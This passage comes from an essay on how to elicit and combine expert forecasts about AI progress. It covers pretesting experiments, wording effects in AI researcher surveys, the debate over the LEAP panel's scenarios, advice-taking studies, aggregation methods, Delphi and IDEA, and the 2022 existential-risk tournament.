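These gains depend on learners finding out the right answer. Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *The Pretesting Effect*, tested how long the answer can be delayed. Students saw a word such as "mouse" and had eight seconds to guess the loosely related word paired with it, in this case "computer". They then saw the right answer either immediately or after a delay. Others read the pairs for the same total time without guessing. The results exclude the roughly 6% of guesses that were correct, so they show the effect of guessing wrongly.

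| When the answer came | Recall after guessing | Recall after reading only | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: immediately | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| First experiment: after 24 hours | 55% | 46% | 9 |
| Second experiment: immediately | 85% | 65% | 20 |
| Second experiment: after 48 hours | 64% | 52% | 12 |

The gain from guessing was smaller after a delay but did not disappear, although the experiments (64 and 25 students) were too small to be sure that it shrank. When students saw the answer a day after guessing and took the test a day after that, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

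People might also remember their wrong guesses instead of the answers. In the first experiment by Mera and colleagues, the guessers got about 60% of the answers right on the final test, and between 23% and 31% of their errors repeated their original guess, so roughly one answer in ten was an old mistake. They still did better overall than the people who had only read the pairs. *Testing before learning* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025) compared guessing with copying out the right answer and also found few repeated mistakes. Both students and older adults did better with guessing.

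People can also remember false information that came from someone else. In *Sorry, Am I Intruding?* (James and Storm, 2025), 128 students answered true-or-false questions either before or after they read a passage. One false statement was that Joan of Arc took a vow of silence, when the vow was actually of chastity. On a later test, students gave the false detail in 13% of cases if they had seen it before reading and 19% if they had seen it afterwards, compared with 3% for facts that the earlier questions had not covered. In another experiment, students saw each statement again with the true information after they had answered, and they gave false details much less often. Organisers should therefore give forecasters the actual result, not just tell them they were wrong.

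These results are reassuring about repeated mistakes, but they provide little evidence about anchoring. Someone who guessed "cheese" for "mouse" can't later give an answer halfway between "cheese" and "computer". But a forecaster who guessed 2050 and then sees evidence for 2035 can say 2044. A test for repeated guesses would miss this error because 2044 is a new answer.

### From facts to forecasts

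A more basic difference between the guessing experiments and forecasting is how long people wait for the answer. The longest wait in the Mera experiments was 48 hours, while a question about 2045 won't be answered for about 19 years. Until then, the forecaster has only evidence, which is less useful as feedback. For example, a strong benchmark result in 2027 wouldn't show that an estimate of 2050 was wrong.

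A long-range estimate could still help by focusing attention, since a forecaster who has committed to a date may read a report on chip supply more carefully. The nearest comparison in the meta-analysis is material closely related to the participants' questions that they had not guessed about. The benefit for that material was *g* = 0.17, or about three points out of 100, compared with 0.01 for unrelated material. If forecasting is similar, we should expect a small benefit from writing down "2045" before reading.

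The tests also measured memory, but forecasting requires judgement as well. A forecaster who knows last year's benchmark scores must still work out what they imply about next year's. Guessing before learning had a smaller effect on questions that required an inference (*g* = 0.28) than on questions about facts (0.58), although the difference could be due to chance. It is unclear whether guessing first would help with a forecast.

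Organisers can match the experiments more closely by asking about the present. Before handing out a briefing, they can ask panelists to guess the current time horizon and how long it took to double, then put the answers in the briefing. This is closer to the experiments because the questions are factual, and panelists get the answers the same day and have to find them among other material. Panelists who discover that their figure was a year out of date also have a clear reason to reconsider their long-range estimate.

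### Short-range companion questions

The best substitute for an answer to the long-range question is a set of related questions that will have answers within months. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the forecasting tournaments that identified the first superforecasters, proposed something similar after a conversation with Saffo in 2013. In his account, which Commoncog quotes, Tetlock mentioned a tournament question about whether North Korea would try to launch a multistage rocket by September. Saffo thought it trivial and said the more fundamental question was how the whole crisis would turn out.

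Tetlock agreed that the bigger question mattered more, but nobody could score an answer to it. He proposed breaking it into many small questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device or fire on South Korea. Each answer would shift the odds of a bad outcome a little. He presented this as an idea to develop, not as a method his tournaments had tested.

The answer to a good companion question would change the long-range estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a milestone will happen by 2045. The companion question is whether the time horizon of the best AI system will double in the next six months. The forecaster thinks this is 70% likely if the milestone will happen by 2045 and 40% likely if it won't. The overall chance of a doubling is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49%. If the doubling happens, the long-range forecast should rise to 0.21/0.49, or 43%.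 If it doesn't, the forecast should fall to 0.09/0.51, or 18%.

If the two figures were 50% and 45%, the long-range forecast would move only to 32% or 28%, so the question would hardly be worth asking for this purpose. Calculating these changes also answers Chin's original complaint, because the forecaster decides how far to move before seeing the result.

Several companion questions can easily provide little more evidence than one. If three questions each have the 70% and 40% figures above and all three come out "yes", multiplying the odds three times, as if the answers were independent, raises the forecast from 30% to 70%. But if all three depend on the same trend in software ability, the second and third answers add little, and the right figure is closer to 43%. It is better to spread the questions across different things the milestone depends on, such as software ability, chip supply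 and how quickly companies adopt new systems.

If the guessing experiments are any guide, someone who answers questions only about software benchmarks will learn about those benchmarks, but their views on robots or electricity supply will improve very little. Accurate six-month forecasts also don't guarantee accuracy over 20 years, because trends can break in the meantime.

Questions that ask for a number give better feedback than yes-or-no questions. A single "no" after a 70% forecast is very weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because it should happen three times in ten. Even with ten independent questions, a forecaster who is right to say 70% each time will get five or fewer "yes" answers about 15% of the time. If someone forecasts a time horizon of 3.4 hours and it turns out to be 7, they see the direction and size of the error at once.

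### A dated record

Some benefits of a written first estimate don't depend on learning. The simplest is that other people can score it. Tetlock complained that many professional forecasters use language too vague to be proved wrong, and a number with a date prevents that. If panelists write their numbers down before any discussion, the organiser also gets independent answers.

A written estimate also protects against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think they expected it. Suppose a forecaster gave three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, and only the first happened. The Brier score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09)/3, or 0.16. A year later, without a record, they might remember saying 90%, 40% and 20%, which would have scored 0.07. They would think their error was less than half of what it was, and would see less reason to revise their other forecasts.

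The record should include what the forecaster expects to happen, but perhaps not a long explanation of why the estimate is right, since people have found false stories harder to give up than false numbers. For example, a forecaster who writes "2050; I will reconsider if the time horizon doubles by June" has something definite to check in June.

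## Asking for the first estimate

Most questions about the future of AI contain numbers or descriptions that a forecaster can anchor on before thinking of an estimate. The best evidence comes from large surveys of AI researchers, because the organisers ask about the same milestone in several ways and assign the versions at random.

### Numbers in the question

In 2023, Grace and colleagues fitted curves to forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task, and found a twofold gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap in the raw answers.

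| What respondents saw | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% |
| Within 20 years | 30% |
| Within 40 years | 50% |

People asked for a date gave the milestone a 50% chance within 20 years. People asked for the chance within 20 years gave it 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap also appears for single occupations. Half of the people asked about 2043 gave at least a 50% chance that AI could replace a retail salesperson by then, compared with about 85% of the people asked for a date.

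One possible reason is that respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years treat them as the sensible range and spread their probabilities across it. The answers don't fit Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for similar gaps, that people asked for a probability start from even odds and adjust too little. A straight line between 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years gives about 23% at 10 years, but people asked directly about 10 years said 10%, which is further from even odds.

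Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) found in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* that people were slightly more accurate when the experimenter fixed the values and asked for probabilities, as the fixed-year form does. The advantage was too small to settle a 20-year disagreement between the two forms.

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" has an even bigger effect. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do the same for every occupation by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before asking the occupations group about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to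 become automatable and say when that would happen. That date set a minimum for the next answer, because all occupations can't be automatable before the last one is. Also, only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Adamczewski combined the two versions and got a median of 2073, which is 26 years later than the widely reported 2047.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an opinion on the spot, so a small change in wording could change their answers a lot. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods supports the first claim, reporting that only about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. A panel of specialists should be less sensitive to wording, though probably not immune to it.

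Examples can anchor people as well. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts handles the problem by keeping every wording from one survey to the next and reporting the differences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round. A panel of 20 people is too small to split between the two forms of the question, but its organiser can put both to everyone. If a panelist names 2046 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%, then later gives a 30% chance by 2046, the organiser can show them both answers and ask which they believe. Grace and colleagues gave each person only one form to avoid confusion, which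 makes sense in a survey that takes about 15 minutes, but a standing panel has time to sort the confusion out.

### The panel's scenario question

A question can anchor people even if it gives them no probability or date to copy. In its first survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

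Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the survey's slow scenario already assumed fast progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write songs that listeners rated as highly as major-label releases. Household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow thought this was close to AGI and pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists could not answer that progress would be slower than all three scenarios. Putting so much progress at the bottom of the scale could lead them to treat it as the minimum and raise their other estimates.

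Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, defended the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in a personal capacity. He argued that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that panelists could understand this. He also said that more scenarios would lengthen the survey and lower the quality of answers, and that other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress. Some people had told the organisers that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that experts expected only 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, so most of them did not seem to find it wildly ambitious. He agreed that an option for slower progress might have been better.

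Yarrow replied that nobody can measure the effect of a wording from answers to that wording alone. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, a defender could have said that panelists saw through the framing, and with 28% a defender could say that they found the scenario reasonable. Yarrow is right, and the size of any anchoring effect remains unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving a random half of the panel a version with a fourth option, "less progress than any of these", and comparing the answers. Murphy said the institute was running tests of this general kind.

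Fast progress on software has made the slow scenario look less extreme. By May 2026, with more than four years to go, METR had measured an AI system completing tasks of about three hours with 80% success, and the scenario required AI to complete only about half of the eight-hour jobs. But panelists could have anchored on the scenario even if it turns out to be accurate.

The institute did correct how it reported the answers, but it kept the same question and three scenarios. It had reported the answers as probabilities, for example that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panelists had actually predicted the share of the panel that would choose each scenario. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure. After criticism from Yarrow and another forum writer, titotal, the institute changed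 the text by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

### The median first or the extremes first

After settling the wording, the organiser has to decide which number to ask for first. The usual worry is that people who give the median first will set their low and high values by moving a little way from it, which makes the range too narrow. The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed for questioning experts, therefore asks for the lowest and highest plausible values first, then the median and the quartiles.

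The four-step question format also begins with the extremes. The forecaster gives a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the extremes. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the format on 79 health and ecology specialists. Because people chose their own confidence levels, the researchers converted the ranges to a common level of 80%. A simple way to do this is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each extreme by 80 over the stated confidence. For example, a forecaster who says 2029 to 2045, with a best guess of 2034 and 60% confidence, gets a range of about 2027 to 2049.

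The converted ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier studies. Two of the three studies also included a three-step version, in which the researchers set the confidence level, and it did worse by 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18). Both versions asked for a low value, a high value and a best guess, so the improvement probably came from letting people state their own confidence. It is not evidence that the extremes should come first.

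Experiments on the median have gone against the usual advice. In *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), Block and Harper found that people who wrote down a best guess before giving a range were less overconfident than people who gave only a range. A harmful anchor should have made them more overconfident. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that people gave better ranges when they answered separate questions about the low and high values than when they gave the whole range at once, and better still when they also gave a median. Each question may make people think again about what they know.

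Asking separately for all three numbers seems to matter more than the order. Starting with the extremes takes no extra effort, so an organiser may as well do it, but it does not guarantee a wide enough range.

### Starting from a base rate or a trend

A forecaster's first number often has no calculation behind it. Alexander describes "Platt's law", Charles Platt's observation that forecasts tend to put transformative AI about 30 years away, no matter when people make them. Thirty years is far enough off that nobody asks for the intermediate steps, but close enough that the forecaster doesn't sound dismissive. An organiser can avoid such a number by asking for a calculation first.

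One option is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple version. If an event has happened in *s* of the last *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For something that has never happened, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *k* years is:

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)

This probability reaches 50% when *k* is *n* + 1, so the median date is about as far in the future as the start of the count is in the past.

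For AGI, the answer therefore depends almost entirely on the starting year. A forecaster in 2026 who counts from 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field its name, has 70 years without AGI and gets a median arrival year of 2097. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, gives 14 years and a median of 2041. The rule is also badly suited to a goal that researchers are visibly approaching, because it treats every year without success the same, regardless of progress.

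The rule does better for events that recur. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, where the site's human forecasts scored 1.25 points better than the base rate from Laplace's rule. On the 56 questions about AI, the advantage was 0.88 points.

For a quantity that researchers measure regularly, a trend line is usually a better starting point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert forecast that the time horizon at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.18 doublings, or one about every seven months. If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027.

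But the median expert expected eight hours in 2030. That is only 1.23 doublings from 3.4 hours, over three to four years. The two forecasts imply that the doubling time would rise from about 7 months to between 29 and 39 months as soon as 2026 ended. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or the two medians may come from different people. Many experts may also have extrapolated for the short-range question and picked a round year for the long-range one. The superforecasters' median of 2028 fits their short-range forecast (3.5 hours) much better, although it also implies some slowing. If the experts had seen a trend line before answering, they would have noticed the mismatch and either explained it or changed a number.

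A trend line is also an anchor, and it looks more objective than a guess. Forecasters who start from September 2027 may adjust too little for a shortage of chips or data. The date also depends on which results the organiser includes. With a doubling time of 4 months, the same calculation gives February 2027, and with 12 months it gives September 2028. It is safer to have forecasters work out two starting points by different methods and write both down than to give them a single trend line. If the two are years apart, that is a good reason to give a wide range.

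### Private and public records

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) ran the classic experiment on written commitment, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Students judged the lengths of lines after learning other people's answers, which were plainly wrong. Before learning those answers, some students wrote their own judgement on a pad they wiped clean after each trial, some on a sheet of paper they expected to throw away, and some on a sheet they signed and handed in. Students who wrote nothing beforehand followed the wrong answers most often. Writing on the pad reduced this somewhat, and writing on the throwaway paper reduced it about as much as writing on the signed sheet did.

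The group in that experiment was wrong, so it was good for students to stick to their judgement. But a forecaster who sticks to 2050 just as firmly will fail to update when other people have better information. The results suggest that keeping an estimate private won't prevent this entirely, because the students resisted the group even when they didn't expect anyone to read what they had written.

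However, the students were resisting social pressure, not evidence. In the peer review trial described earlier, reviewers who had submitted and justified their scores still closed most of the gap when they saw the corrected chart. Nobody had published those scores under the reviewers' names, though. A forecaster who has announced a date in an article or talk also has a reputation to protect, and the experiments with lines can't show how much that adds to the reluctance to revise.

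A sensible compromise is for the organiser to store each first estimate privately and publish only the group's median during the exercise. If accountability matters, the organiser can tell forecasters at the start that their first and last estimates will be published together at the end, so that readers can see a large revision as a response to evidence. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said they found it useful to register predictions for 2025 and compare them with what happened, and they did so again for 2026.

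Recording a short reason with the estimate, as in "2050, because I expect chip supply to limit progress", also helps the organiser. If chip supply later grows faster than expected, the organiser can tell whose estimates should have moved.

### Writing the update rule in advance

Forecasters can go further and write down how much a given result would change their forecast. METR (2025) did something close to this in a pilot study with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. One question was how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on a range of research tasks by 2027. Answering such a question before the result is known commits panelists to part of their next forecast.

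A full rule might work as follows for a time-horizon question. Suppose that on 20 April 2026 the record time horizon at 80% success is 1.5 hours, and a forecaster estimates when a system will reach eight hours. That takes log₂(8/1.5), or about 2.42, doublings. The forecaster expects one doubling a year, so the first estimate is September 2028.

The forecaster also has to decide how much to trust that pace. They think it is right to within about half a doubling a year. They plan to check the record after six months, but new systems arrive irregularly, so half a year of results will measure the pace only to within about one doubling a year. Weighting each by one over the square of its typical error gives weights of 4 and 1, so the weight on own estimate is 80%:

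new pace = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × observed pace

new date = date of check + doublings still needed / new pace

The forecaster works out the consequences in April and writes them down:

| Record on 20 October 2026 | Observed pace (doublings a year) | New pace | New median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 0 | 0.8 | October 2029 |
| 2.1 hours | 1 | 1.0 | September 2028 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 1.2 | December 2027 |
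| 6 hours | 4 | 1.6 | January 2027 |

The second row shows what the forecaster expects, so the estimate doesn't change. With no progress, the estimate moves 13 months later. That may feel like a lot for half a year without news, which is a good reason to decide the size of the shift beforehand.

METR's measurement of just over 3 hours came on 8 May, so a forecaster who waited for the October check would have spent five months with an out-of-date estimate. The rule therefore needs a trigger, such as the 3-hour threshold suggested earlier, as well as a date. On 8 May, 1.37 doublings remained, so even if the forecaster kept the old pace of one doubling a year, the median date would move a year earlier, to September 2027.

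One release is poor evidence about the pace, so the forecaster would wait until October to use that part of the rule. If no better system had appeared by then, the third row would apply, and the estimate would move back to December 2027.

The 80% weight is still a judgement, and a forecaster who writes 95% has built lock-in into the rule. But the organiser can see the figure and ask the forecaster to justify it before either of them knows which way the evidence will point. The forecaster should also say what would make the rule invalid, such as METR replacing its set of tasks, and should be free to depart from the rule for a reason they write down at the time.

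## Showing forecasters other people's estimates

Once the first estimates are in, the organiser has to decide whether panelists should see each other's answers. Other people's estimates can improve a forecast because averaging cancels part of the error. If several people estimate the same quantity and their errors are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, though averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. The average of *n* equally good, independent estimates has a typical error 1/√*n* times that of a single estimate, so averaging four estimates halves the error.

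A panelist gets this benefit only by giving other people's answers enough weight. Someone with five equally good colleagues should give their own estimate a weight of one-sixth, but most people give it far more.

### Estimating without an opinion

In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They asked students in Jerusalem how many calories various foods contain and paid them a little for each answer close to the truth.

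In the first of three experiments, 67 students answered 20 questions each about the calories in foods. About half of them were told the name of each food. They wrote down a first estimate, saw five more that a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 100, and gave a final answer. The other students saw a letter in place of the name ("What is the calorie value of D?"), so they couldn't form an opinion of their own. They had to base their answers on six estimates from people who had known the food.

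Seeing other people's answers helped the students who knew the food, reducing their average error from 91.2 calories to 76.2. But students who didn't know what they were estimating did better, and a simple average of the six numbers on the screen would have been more accurate than either group.

| Average error in calories | Knew the food | Didn't know the food | Plain average of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
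| First experiment (own estimate written down) | 76.2 | 66.0 | 55 |
| Second experiment (no first estimate) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 54 |
| Third experiment (food named afterwards) | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 | 57 |

The students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases. On average, their final answer was 27 calories away from their own first estimate and about 100 away from each of the other five. The final answers of the students without an opinion were about equally far from all six estimates.

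Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also worked out how many opinions the first group had effectively used. The average of two estimates drawn at random had an error of 74.1 calories, and the average of three had an error of 66.8. Students who saw six opinions therefore did slightly worse than someone who averaged two. The average of six was wrong by 55 calories, compared with about 37 (91.2/√6) if the errors had been independent and bell-shaped, because people tend to misjudge the same foods in the same direction.

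The second experiment tested whether writing down a first estimate had caused people to favour numbers near their own. The 89 participants saw the six estimates without first writing down one of their own, and again only half of them knew which food the estimates were for. Those who knew had an error of 76.0, almost the same as before. Knowing the question was enough for them to form a private view and favour the numbers near it.

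Skipping first estimates to avoid lock-in only hides them, because a panelist who reads "When will AGI arrive?" already has a rough date in mind. The comparison between the two experiments shows no sign that writing the number down has an effect, though it can't exclude a small one because the experiments used different students.

The third experiment, with 92 participants, changed the order. Students in one group answered using five estimates without knowing the food, then learned what it was and could revise. They changed their answers about 80% of the time, often by a lot, but their average error rose only slightly, from 63.9 to 66.2. The error was 78.2 for those who had known the food from the start. Forming an opinion after using the advice therefore kept most of the gain in accuracy.

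Learning the food's name made the students more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence that they were within 15% of the truth rose from 44% to 60%. In all three experiments, the students who had no opinion were more accurate and less confident than the others. An organiser who gave extra weight to confident people would have favoured the less accurate group.

### Why people favour their own answer

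Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them but can't see other people's reasons. They doubted anchoring as an alternative explanation for two reasons. In the second experiment, and in the comparison group of the third, students saw the advice without first giving an estimate, so they had no explicit anchor. The main theories of anchoring also describe how one starting number affects a judgement, and explain little about how people combine several.

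Neither point is decisive. People who estimated the year Washington became president by starting from 1776 didn't write that number down first either. A student who reads "orange" could start from a private guess and adjust too little towards the other answers.

They also doubted that people were defending a commitment. Commitment should be strongest when someone has taken a position in public or when changing it would threaten their self-image. These students answered neutral questions alone at a computer, with money at stake, and many readily changed their answers when they learned what the food was. The argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who has published a date.

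*Context of advice*, a review of experiments like these, describes a study by Trouche and colleagues that is hard to reconcile with the idea that people favour their own estimates because they have private reasons for them. The researchers secretly swapped participants' first estimates with the advice. Participants then favoured the other person's number, believing it was theirs, over the one they had actually given. They couldn't have had private reasons for a number they had never thought of, although they may have made some up when they saw it.

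In one experiment described in the review, people gave advice more weight after thinking of reasons why it might be right, and less after thinking of reasons why it might be wrong. An organiser could therefore try asking each panelist, before they revise, for one reason why the group's answer might be better than their own. But giving advice more weight is not always an improvement. In the same set of experiments, people gave some weight to numbers they knew were randomly generated.

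The calorie experiments also differ from AI forecasting because their questions had known answers and participants knew about as much as the people whose estimates they saw. A specialist on a panel of beginners should favour their own answer, as the forecaster with years of study did in the earlier example by giving it 80% of the weight. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that people mostly consult others much like themselves, and that differences in skill within such groups are hard to establish.

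### Letting the organiser do the averaging

The average is most accurate when panelists make their first estimates independently, but panelists who have already formed an opinion give too little weight to everyone else's. An organiser who showed them the other answers first would help each individual but make the group's average worse, because the answers would no longer be independent. The students who didn't know the food did well only because other people had already made estimates without seeing any advice.

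Metaculus hides the community's median for a period after a question opens so that people can't copy it. An organiser can go further and combine the estimates too. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe a panel of doctors that drew up guidelines on when to operate on gallbladders. Its administrator could not express an opinion and combined the members' answers with an averaging formula.

How much this helps depends on the size of the group. Suppose a forecaster keeps a 70% weight on own estimate and splits the rest equally among *n* other people, all equally good and independent. The expected squared error, as a share of what one person would have alone, is:

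0.7² + 0.3²/*n*

| Other people | Error with equal weights | Error with 70% on own estimate | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 59% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 53% |

Favouring your own answer loses little of the possible gain with one partner, but nearly half of it with 19 colleagues. The 70% weight is realistic for large groups too, since the review of advice experiments reports that people gave others' estimates about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight of them.

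Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, found that people working in pairs lost little accuracy by favouring their own answers. The study paired 66 business students and asked them to estimate statistics such as an average family's monthly spending on food. After seeing their partner's answer, students moved only 30.4% of the way towards it, yet their revised answers were about as accurate as the average of each pair's first estimates. Typical answers were wrong by a factor of about 2.4 at first and 2.1 after revision.

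Each pair then had to agree on one number, which reduced the typical error to a factor of about 2.0. Some pairs talked, while others only exchanged written numbers until they matched. Talking worked better, and the difference came from pairs whose first estimates had both been too high or both too low. The average of two such estimates can't be more accurate than the better one, so the partners have to work out which one is better. Discussion helped these pairs with their joint answer, while exchanging numbers hardly did.

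AI forecasters often err in the same direction. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated recent progress, so the average of their forecasts was also too low. A group like that would gain most from finding out why its least wrong member disagreed with the rest. Minson and colleagues found that people revised their estimates more, and became more accurate, when they asked about their partner's reasoning than when they explained their own. Organisers could therefore start a discussion by having panelists question the people with the most extreme answers.

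When panelists do revise, the group's median may not change. Suppose the five people in the earlier example, who gave 2030, 2035, 2040, 2055 and 2070, each move 30% of the way to the median. Their new answers are 2033, 2036.5, 2040, 2050.5 and 2061. The median is still 2040, but the range has shrunk from 40 years to 28. A reader might take the narrower range as a sign that the panel has learned something, although the panelists have received no evidence except each other's estimates.

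In practice, people don't all revise their estimates by the same amount. If less confident people revise more, the final average gives more weight to those who revise less. That improves the answer if those people know more, but the calorie experiments suggest they may not. The organiser can keep the averages from before and after the revision and ask for an explanation if they differ.

### Which average to use

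The formula for combining estimates also matters when they are far apart. In an example from Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, the six estimates of the calories in an orange are 100, 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50. The mean is 131 and the median is 95. A typical orange has well under 100 calories, so the median is closer. It ignores how extreme the 320 is.

For probabilities, the gap between methods can be enormous. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 25% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The mean is about 12.5%. The alternative is to convert each probability to odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives:

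√(0.25/0.75 × 0.001/0.999) ≈ 0.018

Those odds correspond to a probability of 1.8%. The mean is seven times as high because forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% affect it almost equally, whereas they have very different effects on the result of the odds method. The median doesn't solve this problem when a group is divided into two camps, because it falls inside the larger camp and one extra member can move it to the other. An organiser should publish the two camps' answers separately in that case.

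### Delphi and the IDEA procedure

Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is the oldest widely used group procedure that combines private estimates, feedback and averaging. Each panelist answers privately and gives reasons. The organiser sends back a summary, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments without names. Panelists then answer again, and those who stay far from the median often have to explain why. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much, and reports the final median.

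Anonymity protects junior panelists from pressure by senior ones, and written reasons supply some of what the calorie students lacked. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found Delphi more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and about equal in 2. But the summary is also an anchor, and asking panelists to justify only unusual answers makes it easier to agree than to disagree. Panelists may stop changing their answers because they are persuaded or because they are tired of explaining themselves.

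Australian researchers developed a shorter procedure, largely for questions about ecology and biosecurity. Its name, IDEA, stands for the four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each panelist researches the question and gives a private estimate, usually a low value, a high value and a best guess.
2. *Discuss.* The organiser shows everyone's answers without names. The panel discusses what the question means, what evidence exists and why the answers differ. It doesn't try to agree.
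3. *Estimate.* Each panelist privately gives a second answer.
4. *Aggregate.* The organiser combines the second answers with a formula.

This order suits the experimental evidence fairly well. The first answers are independent, people hear reasons as well as numbers, and no panelist has to do the averaging. Asking for only one revision also gives people less time to drift towards the group out of fatigue.

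Researchers have begun to use such procedures for risks from AI. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, ran a Delphi study in which cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI systems with particular benchmark scores would help attackers. The question suits a panel because it divides a large risk into steps that specialists know something about, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

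An organiser who runs several rounds also has to choose what the panel starts from each time. Showing last round's group answer saves time but gives everyone the same anchor. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, modelled a related process, in which two randomly chosen members of a large group revise the group's current answer, then another two revise the result, and so on. In their model:

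new answer = (1 − λ) × (median of the two members' preferred answers and the current one) + λ × current answer

λ measures how strongly the current answer anchors people, from 0 up to just below 1. Suppose the current answer is 2050 and the two members prefer 2035 and 2040. The median of the three is 2040, so the new answer is 2040 with no anchoring and 2045 with λ = 0.5. Tu and Goel proved that when the same people revise two different starting answers, the expected gap between the answers shrinks by at least half each round without anchoring. With λ = 0.5, the guarantee falls to a quarter, so closing 90% of the gap can take about eight rounds instead of four.

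Strong anchoring has a long-run advantage because the answer varies less as pairs come and go, but forecasting panels rarely run long enough to benefit. The model also concerns what people want, such as a rule for a shared laboratory, and treats compromise as the goal, but a compromise forecast can still be wrong. For a panel with two or three rounds, the more relevant result is that strong anchoring slows movement away from the starting answer. This favours asking for fresh private estimates before showing the old median.

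### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much more ambitious attempt to get people to learn from each other. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked in four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
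3. The organisers merged teams from the two groups, whose members then debated and revised.
4. Teams read the arguments that other teams had written, and everyone could revise once more.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for a long time, so the organisers also paid participants more if they correctly predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, as Hadshar explains in a post on the tournament's AI risk forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments too. These rewards gave people a reason to understand the other side, but not necessarily to agree with it.

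Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months, superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

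People did move within the groups. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports how the spread of median answers, measured by the standard deviation, changed during the tournament:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| When will "advanced AI" exist? | Fell 38% | Rose 35% |
| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | Fell 42% | Rose 207% |

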